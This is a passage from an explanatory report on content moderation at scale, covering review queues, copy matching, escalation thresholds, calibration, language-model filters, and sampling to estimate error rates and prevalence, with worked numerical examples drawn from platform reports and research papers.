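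Sharing one queue matters much more. Suppose the ten reviewers each read a different language, so that each has a separate queue, with 9.5 arrivals an hour and capacity for 10. The mean time is then two hours instead of 16 minutes, although the number of people and the amount of work are the same. Facebook's reviewers take only jobs that match their skills, including language, so Facebook faces a version of this problem. A platform that wants equally fast review in a small language has to let the reviewers for that language be idle more often.

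When approvals happen in series, their delays add up. If an item needs three approvals, and each office can handle 100 items an hour and receives 95, the mean time is 36 minutes instead of 12 for a single approval. The slowest office also limits the throughput of the whole chain. If the lawyers can approve only 90 items an hour, their backlog grows by 5 an hour, and hiring more analysts won't stop it.

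Returned work makes this worse. If the last office sends one item in ten back to the start, each item goes through the chain 1.11 times on average. The 95 arrivals become about 106, more than any office can handle, and the queue grows without limit. A military staff with the chain of approvals that Wilcox and Walters describe could fall behind this way even though every office has enough people for the original workload.

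### Which item comes next

When more items arrive than reviewers can check, some will never get a useful review, and the order of review determines which ones. Suppose a reviewer has time for two of the six posts below, all equally likely to be harmful. Post C is a video with a half-life of six hours, and the others have a half-life of two hours.

| Post | Age | Total views if it stays up | Views still to come |
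|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 hours | 64,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 8 hours | 32,000 | 2,000 |
| C | 6 hours | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| D | 2 hours | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| E | Just posted | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| F | Just posted | 500 | 500 |

A reviewer who takes the oldest posts first checks A and B and can prevent at most 3,000 views. One who takes the newest first checks E and F and can prevent 3,500. One who takes the posts with the highest expected future views checks C and D and can prevent 20,000.

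Reviewing the oldest posts first seems fair because every post gets a turn, but in a long overload every review comes late, and posts that are still spreading wait behind older ones. If 120 posts arrive each hour and reviewers can handle 100, the wait grows by 12 minutes every hour. A post that arrives after ten hours waits two hours. If its views have a half-life of two hours, half of them have already happened by the time it is reviewed.

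Reviewing the newest first gives 100 of the 120 a prompt review and leaves the other 20 until the overload ends. An automated writer of Community Notes on X works through posts in this order. This order makes sense if posts differ mainly in age, but it drops any post that isn't reviewed while it is new, including one that gets little attention at first and spreads widely the next day.

When posts are ranked by future views, those with small audiences go unreviewed, such as a threat that only the victim and a few friends will see. Makhijani and colleagues therefore describe a measure of "review value" that also includes severity and how long the review will take.

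A platform can mix these orders. For one set of queues, Makhijani and colleagues tested a priority score that adds the probability of an escalation to a term that grows with the time a job has waited. When waiting time had more weight, fewer jobs missed their deadline, but the escalated jobs took longer. Queues can also be ranked against each other, but if reviewers always serve the top-ranked queue first, a lower one may get no reviewers. Facebook's alternative is to reserve a percentage of reviewers' work for each group of queues. In the simulation, strict ranking achieved more with few reviewers, and reserved shares achieved more once there were enough reviewers to get beyond the top group.

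Ranking by future views has another difficulty, which is that nobody knows what those views will be. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, show that it can pay to wait and see. In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and a reviewer can check one item per period. Counting in thousands of views:

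- A text post gets 2 in each of five periods, or 10 in all.
- A video gets 3 in its first period. Half of the videos then get nothing more, and the other half get 6 in each of the next four periods, or 27 in all.

The average video gets 15 views, so a reviewer who ranks by expected future views always checks the new video and prevents 15 views per period. A more patient reviewer lets each video run for one period. If it becomes popular, the reviewer checks it next and prevents the remaining 24 views. If it doesn't, the reviewer checks a new text post and prevents 10. That averages 17 per period, because the reviewer no longer spends time on videos that nobody was going to watch.

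Gocmen and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, turned this idea into a practical rule. It multiplies the probability of a violation by the sum of the post's latest views and its predicted future views, but caps the prediction. The cap prevents a small chance of an enormous audience from moving a post to the front of the queue. If the post does spread widely, the reviewer can still catch it soon afterward.

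In simulations using the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, where reviewers could check between 1 and 20 percent of the queue, the rule produced at least 3.6 percent fewer views of violating content than review orders that Meta has used or studied. Put another way, the platform could get the same result with 11 to 20 percent fewer reviewer hours. The violation probabilities were random numbers, and YouTube videos gather views slowly, so the gain on a platform like X could be quite different.

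### One decision for many copies

So far, every item has needed its own review. But suppose software can recognise copies of items a reviewer has already judged, and these copies make up 30 percent of the 120 items an hour in the surge. Only 84 items an hour then reach the team, so the backlog does not grow and the mean time is under 4 minutes.

Copying is common enough for this to matter. *Duplicating Deceit* (2025), a study of Indian accounts on X that had copied known misinformation, found 514,958 duplicate tweets from 4,938 accounts, an average of about 104 each.

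The best-known test of copy matching followed the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that fewer than 200 people watched during the broadcast, and that the original video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it. Facebook then made a hash of the video, a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise visually similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies. Reviewing that many at 100 an hour, day and night, would have taken a team more than 20 months.

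Software blocked over 1.2 million of those copies at upload, before anyone could see them. Facebook removed about 300,000 more after they were posted. Rosen explains in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that some people kept editing the video to defeat the matching, while others accidentally made it harder to match by filming a television or recording their screens. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack to catch copies that looked too different to match visually.

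The 300,000 includes only copies that Facebook found in the first day. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that copies were still on Facebook a year later. Facebook also did not say how many people saw the copies that got through, which would be a better measure of the harm.

Matching could not begin until someone had identified the original video, and the order in which Facebook reviewed reports may have delayed this. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook sped up review of reports about live videos, but did so for recently ended videos only if the report was about suicide. The first report gave another reason, so it went through a different procedure. Facebook acted within minutes once the New Zealand police contacted it.

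The Christchurch video was also unusually easy to judge. Facebook banned every copy, even in a news report or a post condemning the attack, so the first decision applied to all of them. The meaning of most content depends on who posts it and why, so an image match alone is not enough to decide whether it breaks the rules.

Current systems group similar items as well as copies. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system TikTok uses for new harmful trends. Moderators or software pick a few example videos, and the system compares every new upload with them. Depending on how close the match is, it may restrict the video or send it to a reviewer. In three trends of 120 to 225 videos each, it found at least 95 percent of the videos, while TikTok's ordinary classifier found at most about 2 percent. TikTok can respond to a new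 trend this way within a day, whereas updating a classifier takes five days on average. A day is still slow for a trend that peaks in an afternoon, but matching can be quick once the examples are in place. *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes a system that recognises reproduced videos by picture, sound and text in under 30 seconds.

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar way of grouping advertisements. Google started with 400 million images from 30 days of advertising, filtered out unlikely violations and duplicates, picked representatives of the remaining groups, and applied each decision to similar images. That left about 400,000 reviews. A language model did the reviewing, but the reduction would be the same for a human team, which at 100 reviews an hour would need 4,000 hours instead of 4 million. Part of the reduction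 came from filtering, so these figures don't show that one decision safely covered a thousand advertisements.

A past decision can also serve as a precedent for a new case. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that keeps a library of about 100,000 violations identified by human moderators. For each new video, the software finds the three most similar violations and gives them to a model as reference. In a simulated test, this raised the share of otherwise missed violations that the system caught from 51.1 to 53.6 percent, but the share of its flagged videos that broke the rules fell from 85.4 to 78.3 percent. The proportion of mistakes among flagged videos therefore rose by almost half, though Yang and colleagues call the loss of precision slight.

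Precedents work better when they are varied. In *Case as Judge* (2026), the accuracy score of a similar library rose by 19.8 points as the library grew from 1,000 cases to 40,000. When a quarter of the cases were near-duplicates, the score fell from 83.8 to 81.8. A reviewer therefore adds less to such a library by judging forty versions of the same video than by judging forty different videos.

### When the copied decision is wrong

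When software applies one decision to thousands of posts, a mistake in that decision affects all of them. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta later added the cartoon to a bank of images that its software removes automatically, and in January 2022 the software deleted the user's post, along with other people's copies. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, reported that 215 users appealed and that 98 percent of them won. Even so, the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

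Reviewers had therefore found the mistake about 210 times, but each time they restored only one post. The Board recommended that Meta recheck any banked image whose removals are often overturned on appeal, and that it publish error rates for the banks. Meta said in its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, that it was starting to test a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find such images.

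Matching does not necessarily increase the average number of mistakes. Suppose reviewers are wrong 5 percent of the time, and people post 1,000 copies of an acceptable cartoon. If reviewers judge each copy separately, they wrongly remove about 50. If matching applies one reviewer's decision to every copy, there is a 95 percent chance of no mistakes and a 5 percent chance of 1,000, which also averages 50. But if that one decision is wrong, the cartoon disappears from the platform entirely, which is much worse for public debate than losing one copy in twenty.

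Matching saves enough time to allow a more careful decision. If three reviewers judge the cartoon independently and the majority decides, the chance of a mistake falls from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent, and the expected number of wrongful removals falls from 50 to about 7. This takes two extra reviews and still saves 997. These figures are wrong if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because none of them knows Colombian politics. A second and third opinion then add little, and the platform has to depend on appeals to find the error.

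## Escalation: choosing which cases a person sees

Copy matching reduces the number of reviews, but usually leaves more than reviewers can handle. Escalation means sending a person the items where a review seems likely to do the most good, while software decides the rest. It differs from sampling, which picks items at random to measure how well the system works.

Escalated items are a poor guide to the system's overall error rate. Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions, and reviewers check the 1,000 most doubtful and find that 300 are wrong. The software's overall error rate is 4.8 percent if 2 percent of the other 9,000 decisions are wrong, and 21 percent if 20 percent of them are, but the reviewers find the same 300 mistakes in both cases.

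### Two thresholds

The usual escalation rule has two thresholds. Software leaves up posts with low scores, removes posts with high scores, and sends the rest to people. The right thresholds depend on the loss from each outcome. Suppose the loss is 10 units for leaving up a harmful post, 5 for removing an acceptable one, and 1 for a review. If a post has probability p of being harmful, the average loss is 10p for keeping it and 5(1 − p) for removing it. A review is worthwhile only if both of these are greater than 1, which means p is between 0.1 and 0.8.

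Some systems use only one of the thresholds. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes a rule under which software either removes a post that users have reported or passes it to a person. For new posts that nobody has reported, software either skips the post or passes it to a person. Reported posts are likely enough to be harmful that a person should look at any the software does not remove, but there are far too many new posts to do the same for them.

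A platform can also set the threshold according to how many cases its reviewers have time to read. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates a system that ranks the tweets in each language and sends reviewers as many from the top as they can read. If k people review each tweet, M moderators who each work h hours a day and read r tweets an hour can check M × r × h / k tweets a day. For example, ten moderators who work eight hours at 60 tweets an hour, with three people reviewing each tweet, can check 1,600 a day, which is 0.16 percent of the tweets in a language with a million a day.

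### Calibration

The two thresholds work as intended only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5 percent of the posts that score 0.05 are harmful, about 70 percent of those that score 0.70, and so on. If 15 percent of the posts that score 0.05 are harmful, leaving one up causes an average loss of 1.5 units. A review would cause a smaller loss, but no reviewer will see the post. A model can have this problem even if it ranks posts in the right order. For example, halving every score would keep the order the same but move many posts out of the middle band.

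According to *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and 10 to 20 percent of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta then raised its removal thresholds, required several layers of review in some cases, and switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes. It reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter. Most kinds of violating content did not become more common, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent.

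Calibration is also difficult with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how often it is right. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision was correct. The second model uses the probabilities the language model assigned to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it answered that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive. A case with inconclusive evidence can go to a senior reviewer, but if the policy is inconclusive, the people who write it need to know. Prompting the language model to reason step by step raised its confidence and made calibration worse.

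One test used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on about 900 decisions about English texts, 150 of them wrong. The best simpler rule, which used the gap between the model's two most probable answers, escalated 331 decisions (37 percent), while the second model escalated 148 (16 percent). The published accuracy scores imply that reviewers would have found about 117 errors under the simpler rule and 105 under the second model. The second model therefore needed less than half as many reviews but would have missed about 12 more errors. Results on videos in 12 languages were less consistent, and for three of the nine language models the second model cost no less than the best simpler rule.

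Bachar and colleagues report that the second model cut costs from $132 to $38, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. They price a review at about 64 percent of the cost of a mistake, so escalation saves money only if more than 64 percent of the escalated decisions are wrong. About 71 percent of the second model's escalated decisions are wrong, just enough to save money, compared with 35 percent for the simpler rule. If each caught error is counted once, the cost is roughly $120 with the second model, over $200 with the simpler rule, and $127 with no review. A platform with cheaper reviewers or costlier mistakes would gain more from escalation.

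### Weighing a review against the queue

The fixed cost per review assumed so far may cover wages, but it leaves out delay, which varies with the queue. One more item causes almost no delay when reviewers are idle but holds up many others when the queue is long. Research on "learning to defer", which studies when software should hand a decision to a person, has mostly ignored this. Lykouris and Weng include the queue in the calculation.

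The model divides time into short periods, and every post belongs to a type that software can recognise. Keeping a post on the platform has a cost in each period, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is worth having. Posts of the same type can have different costs, and only a reviewer can find out the cost of a particular post.

1. The software works out the average loss per period from keeping every post of that type, which comes from the harmful ones, and from removing every post of that type, which comes from the good ones.
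2. It takes whichever action has the smaller average loss, r. That action stands unless a reviewer reverses it.
3. It multiplies r by the post's lifetime, ℓ, which is the number of periods in which people will view it. The result, rℓ, is the loss that an immediate review could avoid.
4. It sends the post to the review queue only if β × r × ℓ ≥ Q, where Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
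5. When reviewers are free, they take the oldest post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

Q represents the delay that one more post would impose on the others. The constant β converts avoidable loss into queue length. Lykouris and Weng set it at 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime of any type.

Suppose type A consists of insults between users, half of them abuse and half jokes among friends. Type B consists of posts that show a terrorist group's flag, a fifth of them recruitment material and the rest news reports.

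| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping a post, per period | +1 or −1, equally likely | +10 with chance 0.2, otherwise −1 |
| Average cost | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average loss if software keeps them all | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Average loss if software removes them all | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Best automatic decision | Either | Remove |
| Loss that a review can avoid, per period | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A two-threshold rule based on average loss would probably send type A to reviewers, because an average of 0 is as borderline as possible, and remove type B automatically. But four out of five type B removals would be mistakes, and reviewing type B avoids more loss than reviewing type A. A rule based on the probability of harm could be even worse, because a 20 percent chance may look low enough to leave type B up, which loses 2.0 per period.

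If both types have a lifetime of 100 periods, β is 1/√200, or about 0.07. The product βrℓ is then 3.5 for type A and 5.7 for type B. With four posts of each type waiting, the software sends a new type B post to the queue but not a new type A post. If type A posts instead stay in circulation for 400 periods, the products become 7.1 for type A and 2.8 for type B, and the queue has room for more insults (type A) than flags (type B).

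Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its regret, which is how much more it loses per period than an ideal planner. The planner has the same number of reviewers but knows in advance what will arrive, and its reviews take no time. Suppose one post arrives in each period, and the team finishes one review every two periods on average. The planner sends half of the posts to reviewers and loses rℓ/2 per period on the rest. Software without reviewers loses rℓ, so its regret is rℓ/2. Sending every post to reviewers also fails, with a regret of at least rℓ/6, because the queue grows until posts reach the end of their lifetime before anyone checks them.

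The regret of both simple policies can therefore grow in proportion to ℓ, written Ω(ℓ). Lykouris and Weng prove that the regret of their rule grows no faster than the square root of ℓ, written O(√(Kℓ)). If lifetimes become 100 times longer, this bound becomes only 10 times larger. They also prove that any deterministic policy has a worst-case regret of at least √ℓ/6 under steady conditions, so the square root is the best growth rate such a policy can achieve.

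Fixed thresholds can do as badly as software alone, because in the worst case every post falls outside the middle band and the reviewers have nothing to do. The new rule avoids this because its threshold is low when the queue is short and rises as the queue gets longer. In one simulation, where review capacity fell by more than three quarters for a fifth of the time, the new rule's regret stayed close to zero. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that adjusted to staffing and the rate of new posts but not to the actual queue.

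These results depend on the assumption that a reviewer always discovers a post's true cost, but reviewers make mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared trained reviewers' judgments with those of subject experts in two policy areas. A majority vote of three reviewers scored 2.7 to 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms.

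Reviewer mistakes can change which posts deserve a review. If reviewers misjudge a share e of posts, a review avoids an average loss of 0.5 − e for type A and 0.8 − 2.8e for type B. If they misjudge more than one post in six, type A is the better use of their time, because a mistake on type B can restore a post that causes a loss of 10 per period. If they misjudge more than two in seven, reviewing type B does more harm than leaving it to the software.

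The model also assumes that a post does the same harm in every period of its lifetime. Most posts get their views early, so a late review is worth less than the model implies.

### Blind spots

Reviewers' decisions train the software, so an escalation rule also determines what the software can learn. If a type of post never reaches a reviewer, the software may keep misclassifying it indefinitely.

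One common way to prevent this is optimism, where the software assumes that reviewing an unfamiliar type of post would avoid the most loss consistent with the evidence so far. This tends to send unfamiliar posts to reviewers, but Lykouris and Weng show in a simulation that it can fail. Half of the simulated text posts and 95 percent of the videos are harmful, but the software begins with no information about either. Videos have a tenth of the lifetime of text posts and start to arrive only after a queue of text posts has formed.

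Even on the most optimistic estimate, a short-lived video justifies only a short queue. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers always take a text post next. Reviewers see none of the about 38,000 videos that arrive during the simulation. The software's estimate of a video's average cost stays at its starting value of zero, and the software leaves every video up.

The remedy is a second queue for learning, which holds only one post at a time. If past reviews leave it unclear whether a type's average harm is above or below zero, the next post of that type goes into this queue, and reviewers take it first. The total number of these reviews grows with the logarithm of time, so they take a shrinking share of the reviewers' work. In the simulation, they let the software identify the videos as harmful early on.

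Real posts vary in more ways than text versus video, and a platform could never review enough examples of every kind. Lykouris and Weng therefore extend the method to posts described by numerical features, so that reviewing one post also improves the estimates for similar posts. The guarantee for this version need not get worse as the number of types increases.

The learning queue still picks posts for their expected benefit, so it does not replace random checks for hidden errors. It also depends on the assumption that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within a type never changes. Suppose reviewers have established that a certain phrase is harmless, and extremists then adopt it as a code word. The old reviews keep the software's estimate firm, so new posts with the phrase may not enter the learning queue. Lykouris and Weng list changes in content among the problems they leave open.

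### Confident errors and hostile content

A confident error is a wrong decision on a post whose score is far from the middle band. Even perfect calibration would not eliminate these errors, because 1 percent of the posts that score 0.01 would still be harmful, or 10 million of every billion posts with that score.

High scores can be just as misleading. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an average of 38 percent of the top 0.5 percent of tweets by hate score in each language were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained profanity or aggression but did not target a protected group. Software that automatically removed the highest-scoring tweets would delete many of these, and no reviewer would see them unless the user appealed.

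A harmful post can also get an accurate score and still escape moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined the social network Bluesky, whose automatic moderator applies fixed thresholds to scores from an outside classifier, Hive. Some harmful posts fell just short of a threshold, and the system treated them the same as posts that scored 0.10. A middle band for human review would have included them. Other posts scored near the maximum in categories for which Bluesky had written no rule, so their scores triggered no action and more reviewers would not have helped. The study suggests using models that read the policy itself instead of a fixed list of categories.

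Someone who wants to avoid review can design posts to score low. They can post variations from throwaway accounts, note which ones stay up, and use those for the real campaign. This also undermines calibration, because engineers measured it on a different mix of posts. Suppose 10,000 ordinary posts score 0.05 and 500 of them are harmful, which matches the score. An opponent then adds 1,000 harmful posts designed to get the same score. Now 1,500 of the 11,000 posts are harmful, or almost 14 percent. With the costs used earlier, posts in this group are worth reviewing, but their low scores still keep them out of review.

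Ranking posts by audience does not necessarily solve this. Gocmen and colleagues propose multiplying views by the probability of a violation, so a probability near zero can keep even a very popular post out of review. A platform could instead send every post above a certain number of views to a person, regardless of that probability. This would catch the most influential posts, which are few enough for people to check, but an opponent could respond by spreading the same message over many smaller posts.

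In cognitive warfare, the opponent may not need to disguise anything. A true story that inflames a real grievance breaks no rule, so a low score is correct, and escalating more individual posts would not expose the campaign.

It makes more sense to escalate a group of accounts as a single case. Suppose 500 posts come from accounts that were created in the same week and repeat each other within minutes. An investigator can review the posts together and decide whether one operator controls the accounts. In Lykouris and Weng's model, the avoidable loss on each post may be too small to justify a place in the queue, but the total for 500 posts could justify a day of an investigator's time. The software then needs to score coordination between accounts as well as content, and opponents will try to keep that score low too.

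### Language models as filters

Until recently, people reviewed the middle band. Companies now often put a language model between the first classifier and the reviewer, so that people see only the cases the model cannot decide or is not allowed to decide.

In its report for early 2025, Meta said it had begun using language models to remove posts from review queues when the models determined with high confidence that the posts broke no rule. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but a flagged post designed to look harmless can now avoid human review by getting past this second automatic check. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* describes a test in which a newer model detected celebrity impersonation better than both the existing software and human reviewers. Meta planned to reduce human review wherever software could easily take over and to keep people for the most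 sensitive and difficult cases.

By June 2026, AI had taken over half of Meta's content review, handling cases that older systems would have escalated to people, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. So the models now decide much of the middle band themselves.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On Meta's averages, the models do somewhat better than human reviewers, which is the right comparison for a filter that replaces them. Meta also says that it deploys a model only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods, and that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. But an employee quoted by The Decoder said that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The models could also miss new kinds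 of content, because Meta trains them on past decisions by human reviewers, and if people decide fewer cases, the models will have fewer new decisions to learn from.

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TikTok's filter, which has two automatic stages. The first compares each new video with a bank of example violations, much like the system for new trends that Liang and colleagues describe. It excludes 97.5 percent of videos from further checks and passes the rest to a language model that can also process images. On a platform with 100 million new videos a day, the language model would have to examine only 2.5 million. The whole system uses 1.5 percent of the computing power needed to run the language model on every video, and the first stage adds no delay.

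In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system took automatic action on 41 percent more videos, and its precision (the share of flagged videos that broke a rule) improved by 19 percent. Neither stage involves a person, so the results measure how well a filter can narrow the traffic, not how well people handle what is left.

Every stage of a filter can miss violations, and the losses compound. If the first stage passes on 90 percent of the violations and the second catches 80 percent of those, the system catches 72 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their first stage can miss violations. Their main accuracy test does not count these misses because all 50,000 test videos were ones the first stage had passed on, so it has the same problem as judging a whole system by its escalated cases.

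Software at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, also approves or blocks content automatically when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to manual review, according to *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025). In an offline test for a video platform, a new training method increased the share of content decided automatically by 15.3 percent. The paper says this cut the cost of manual review by the same percentage, but the two figures match only if the software was already deciding half of the content. If it was deciding 80 percent, the same increase would bring it to 92 percent and cut manual review by about 60 percent. The measure also counts automatic decisions whether or not they are correct, so an overconfident model would score well.

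The cases left for people are harder than average. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends that language models decide easy cases quickly and help with the hard ones by giving reasons and citing the relevant parts of the policy. This could shorten each review, but a reviewer who relies on the model's reasons may repeat its mistakes.

Whether a filter shortens the wait depends on how many reviewers the company keeps. Suppose a team can handle 100 items an hour and receives 95, so that the mean time is 12 minutes. If a language model handles half of the items and the team stays the same size, the mean time falls to about one minute. If the company also halves the team, the mean time doubles to 24 minutes, because a smaller team with the same utilisation clears a backlog more slowly. Meta employees have described cuts on this scale, with some teams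 reduced to two thirds or even half of their former staff, according to Harrison Dupré. If the remaining items are also harder and each takes 10 percent longer, the halved team can finish only about 45 an hour while 47 or 48 arrive, so the queue keeps growing.

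## Sampling: checking a fraction of decisions

Escalation leaves most decisions to software. With sampling, people check a random fraction of those decisions afterwards, so the checks don't slow the software down.

In the earlier example, checking the 1,000 most doubtful decisions could not show whether 2 percent or 20 percent of the other 9,000 were wrong. Checking a random 300 of those 9,000 would show which, because reviewers would find about 6 mistakes if the error rate were 2 percent and about 60 if it were 20 percent.

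Posts don't have to wait for a sample check, so reviewers can take their time. But a check rarely helps the person affected by a mistake. Suppose software makes a million decisions a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Reviewers who check 600 decisions will find, and can reverse, about 12 of the 20,000 mistakes. The rest stand. Beyond those reversals, the sample helps only if it leads someone to fix the software.

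### How many checks, and how soon

If a share p of the checked decisions are wrong and n is the number of checks, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 600 checks find an error rate of 2 percent, the margin of error is 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 0.9 and 3.1 percent. The margin is about the same whether the 600 are drawn from 100,000 decisions or 100 million, which is why sampling suits large platforms. However, halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

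The formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Instead, if n checks turn up no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 300 checks, the limit is 1 percent. If the true rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of 300 checks without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

Sampling works poorly for systems that rarely act. If a military staff's software has identified 20 hostile campaigns and all 20 are real, its long-run error rate could still be as high as 14 percent. People can review every decision at that volume anyway.

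Error rates also change, and the number of daily checks determines how soon anyone notices. The table assumes a million decisions a day and an error rate that rises overnight from 2 to 4 percent.

| Checks per day | Errors expected at 2% | Errors expected at 4% | Days to collect 600 checks | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 24 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 60,000 |
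| 60 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 10 | 200,000 |

Suppose the platform raises an alarm whenever 600 checks contain 21 or more errors. At 600 checks a day, chance alone would set it off about once every three months. After the error rate doubles, the alarm has about a 75 percent chance of going off on the first day and a 94 percent chance of going off by the second. At 60 checks a day, finding three or more errors in a day means little, because that happens about one day in eight when nothing has changed. Collecting 600 checks at that rate takes ten days, so the delay in detecting a change depends mostly on the checking rate. Cutting that delay from ten days to one takes 18 more reviewer hours a day, at the earlier rate of 30 posts an hour.

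The time reviewers take to label the sample adds to this latency. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that human labelling took days to weeks at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. The company now uses a language model to label most of the sample in under 24 hours.

Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". It did not give the number of days or explain how it noticed the bug.

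### Small groups

A language with 1 percent of the volume gets about 6 of the 600 checks. If the software starts getting 30 percent of decisions in that language wrong, the overall error rate rises only from 2 to about 2.3 percent, and the expected number of errors in the sample rises from 12 to fewer than 14. Nobody would notice that change. Looking at the six checks separately helps little, because there is a 12 percent chance that all six decisions are correct.

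Stratified sampling fixes this by dividing the decisions into groups and drawing a separate sample from each. Suppose reviewers check 150 decisions in the small language and 450 in all the others, and find 45 and 9 errors. The rates are 30 percent and 2 percent. The simple total, 54 errors in 600 checks, would give 9 percent, which is far too high because the small language is overrepresented. Weighting each group by its share of the volume gives the right figure:

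0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.3%

The margin of error for the small language is now about 7 points, which is small enough to detect a serious problem. The margin for the whole system rises only from 1.2 to 1.3 points.

A platform can also stratify by part of its service. In an example from Meta's *Prevalence*, if people see more violations in Groups than in their main feed, the company samples Groups at a higher rate. But a platform can stratify only by things it records. Snapchat says it does not generally track the language of content, so it cannot easily draw a separate sample of posts in Estonian.

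Someone also has to know in advance which groups matter. The police cartoon from Colombia belonged to no obvious group, and a few hundred wrongful removals would almost never turn up in a small sample from many millions. A campaign of 500 coordinated posts is just as hard to find this way, and each post might look harmless by itself. Sampling accounts has a better chance of finding one. Meta samples active Facebook accounts to estimate how many are fake, but this does not show which accounts work together.

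### Counting views instead of posts

A random sample of posts gives a post that nobody read the same weight as one that a million people read. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, of which 990 get 100 views each and 10 get 100,000 each. Ten posts are harmful, nine with 100 views and one with 100,000. Harmful posts then make up 1 percent of all posts but about 9 percent of views.

Meta samples views to estimate prevalence, the share of all views that went to violating content. A prevalence of 0.20 percent means 20 such views in every 10,000. YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* says excludes spam. Both measures show what got past the whole system, including human reviewers. Neither counts wrongful removals, because a removed post gets no more views. Like a review queue ranked by views, they also give almost no weight to posts with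 small audiences.

Violations are so rare that a random sample of views must be very large to measure their prevalence precisely. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. A simple random sample would need more than a million labelled views to produce a range that narrow. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence. A random sample of about 7,500 views with no violations would support a limit of 0.04 percent.

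Pinterest reduces the work by sampling risky posts more heavily, as Dobi and colleagues describe:

1. Existing safety models give each post a risk score.
2. The system multiplies the post's views that day by its score plus a small constant, and the post's chance of selection is proportional to the result.
3. A language model labels the selected posts under Pinterest's written policy.
4. The estimate corrects for the uneven chances. If two posts have the same views and one was ten times as likely to be selected, that one counts a tenth as much.

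Escalation has no such correction. The small constant also gives a post with a score of zero some chance of selection, so sampling can still catch the confident errors that escalation misses.

In three policy areas, using the scores made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone did. The method still works with a poor risk model. In a simulation where the scores became much less informative, the 95 percent range widened by 63 percent, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the truth. Relying too heavily on the scores also widens the range. When Dobi and colleagues raised the scores to the fourth power, it became almost three times as wide, because any low-scoring violation in the sample then had a very large effect on the estimate.

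### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Software can label every item, but it makes mistakes, and people can label only a few. Combining the two gives a better estimate than either alone. Suppose a model flags 3.0 percent of all items. In a random sample that people have also labelled, the model flags 2.8 percent and people find that 2.2 percent are harmful. The model therefore overstates the rate by 0.6 points in the sample, and subtracting this from its figure for all items gives

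3.0% − (2.8% − 2.2%) = 2.4%

The human reviewers' estimate of 2.2 percent is also unbiased, but it doesn't use the model's flags. The model flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the whole platform, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few harmful items, and the corrected figure adjusts for this.

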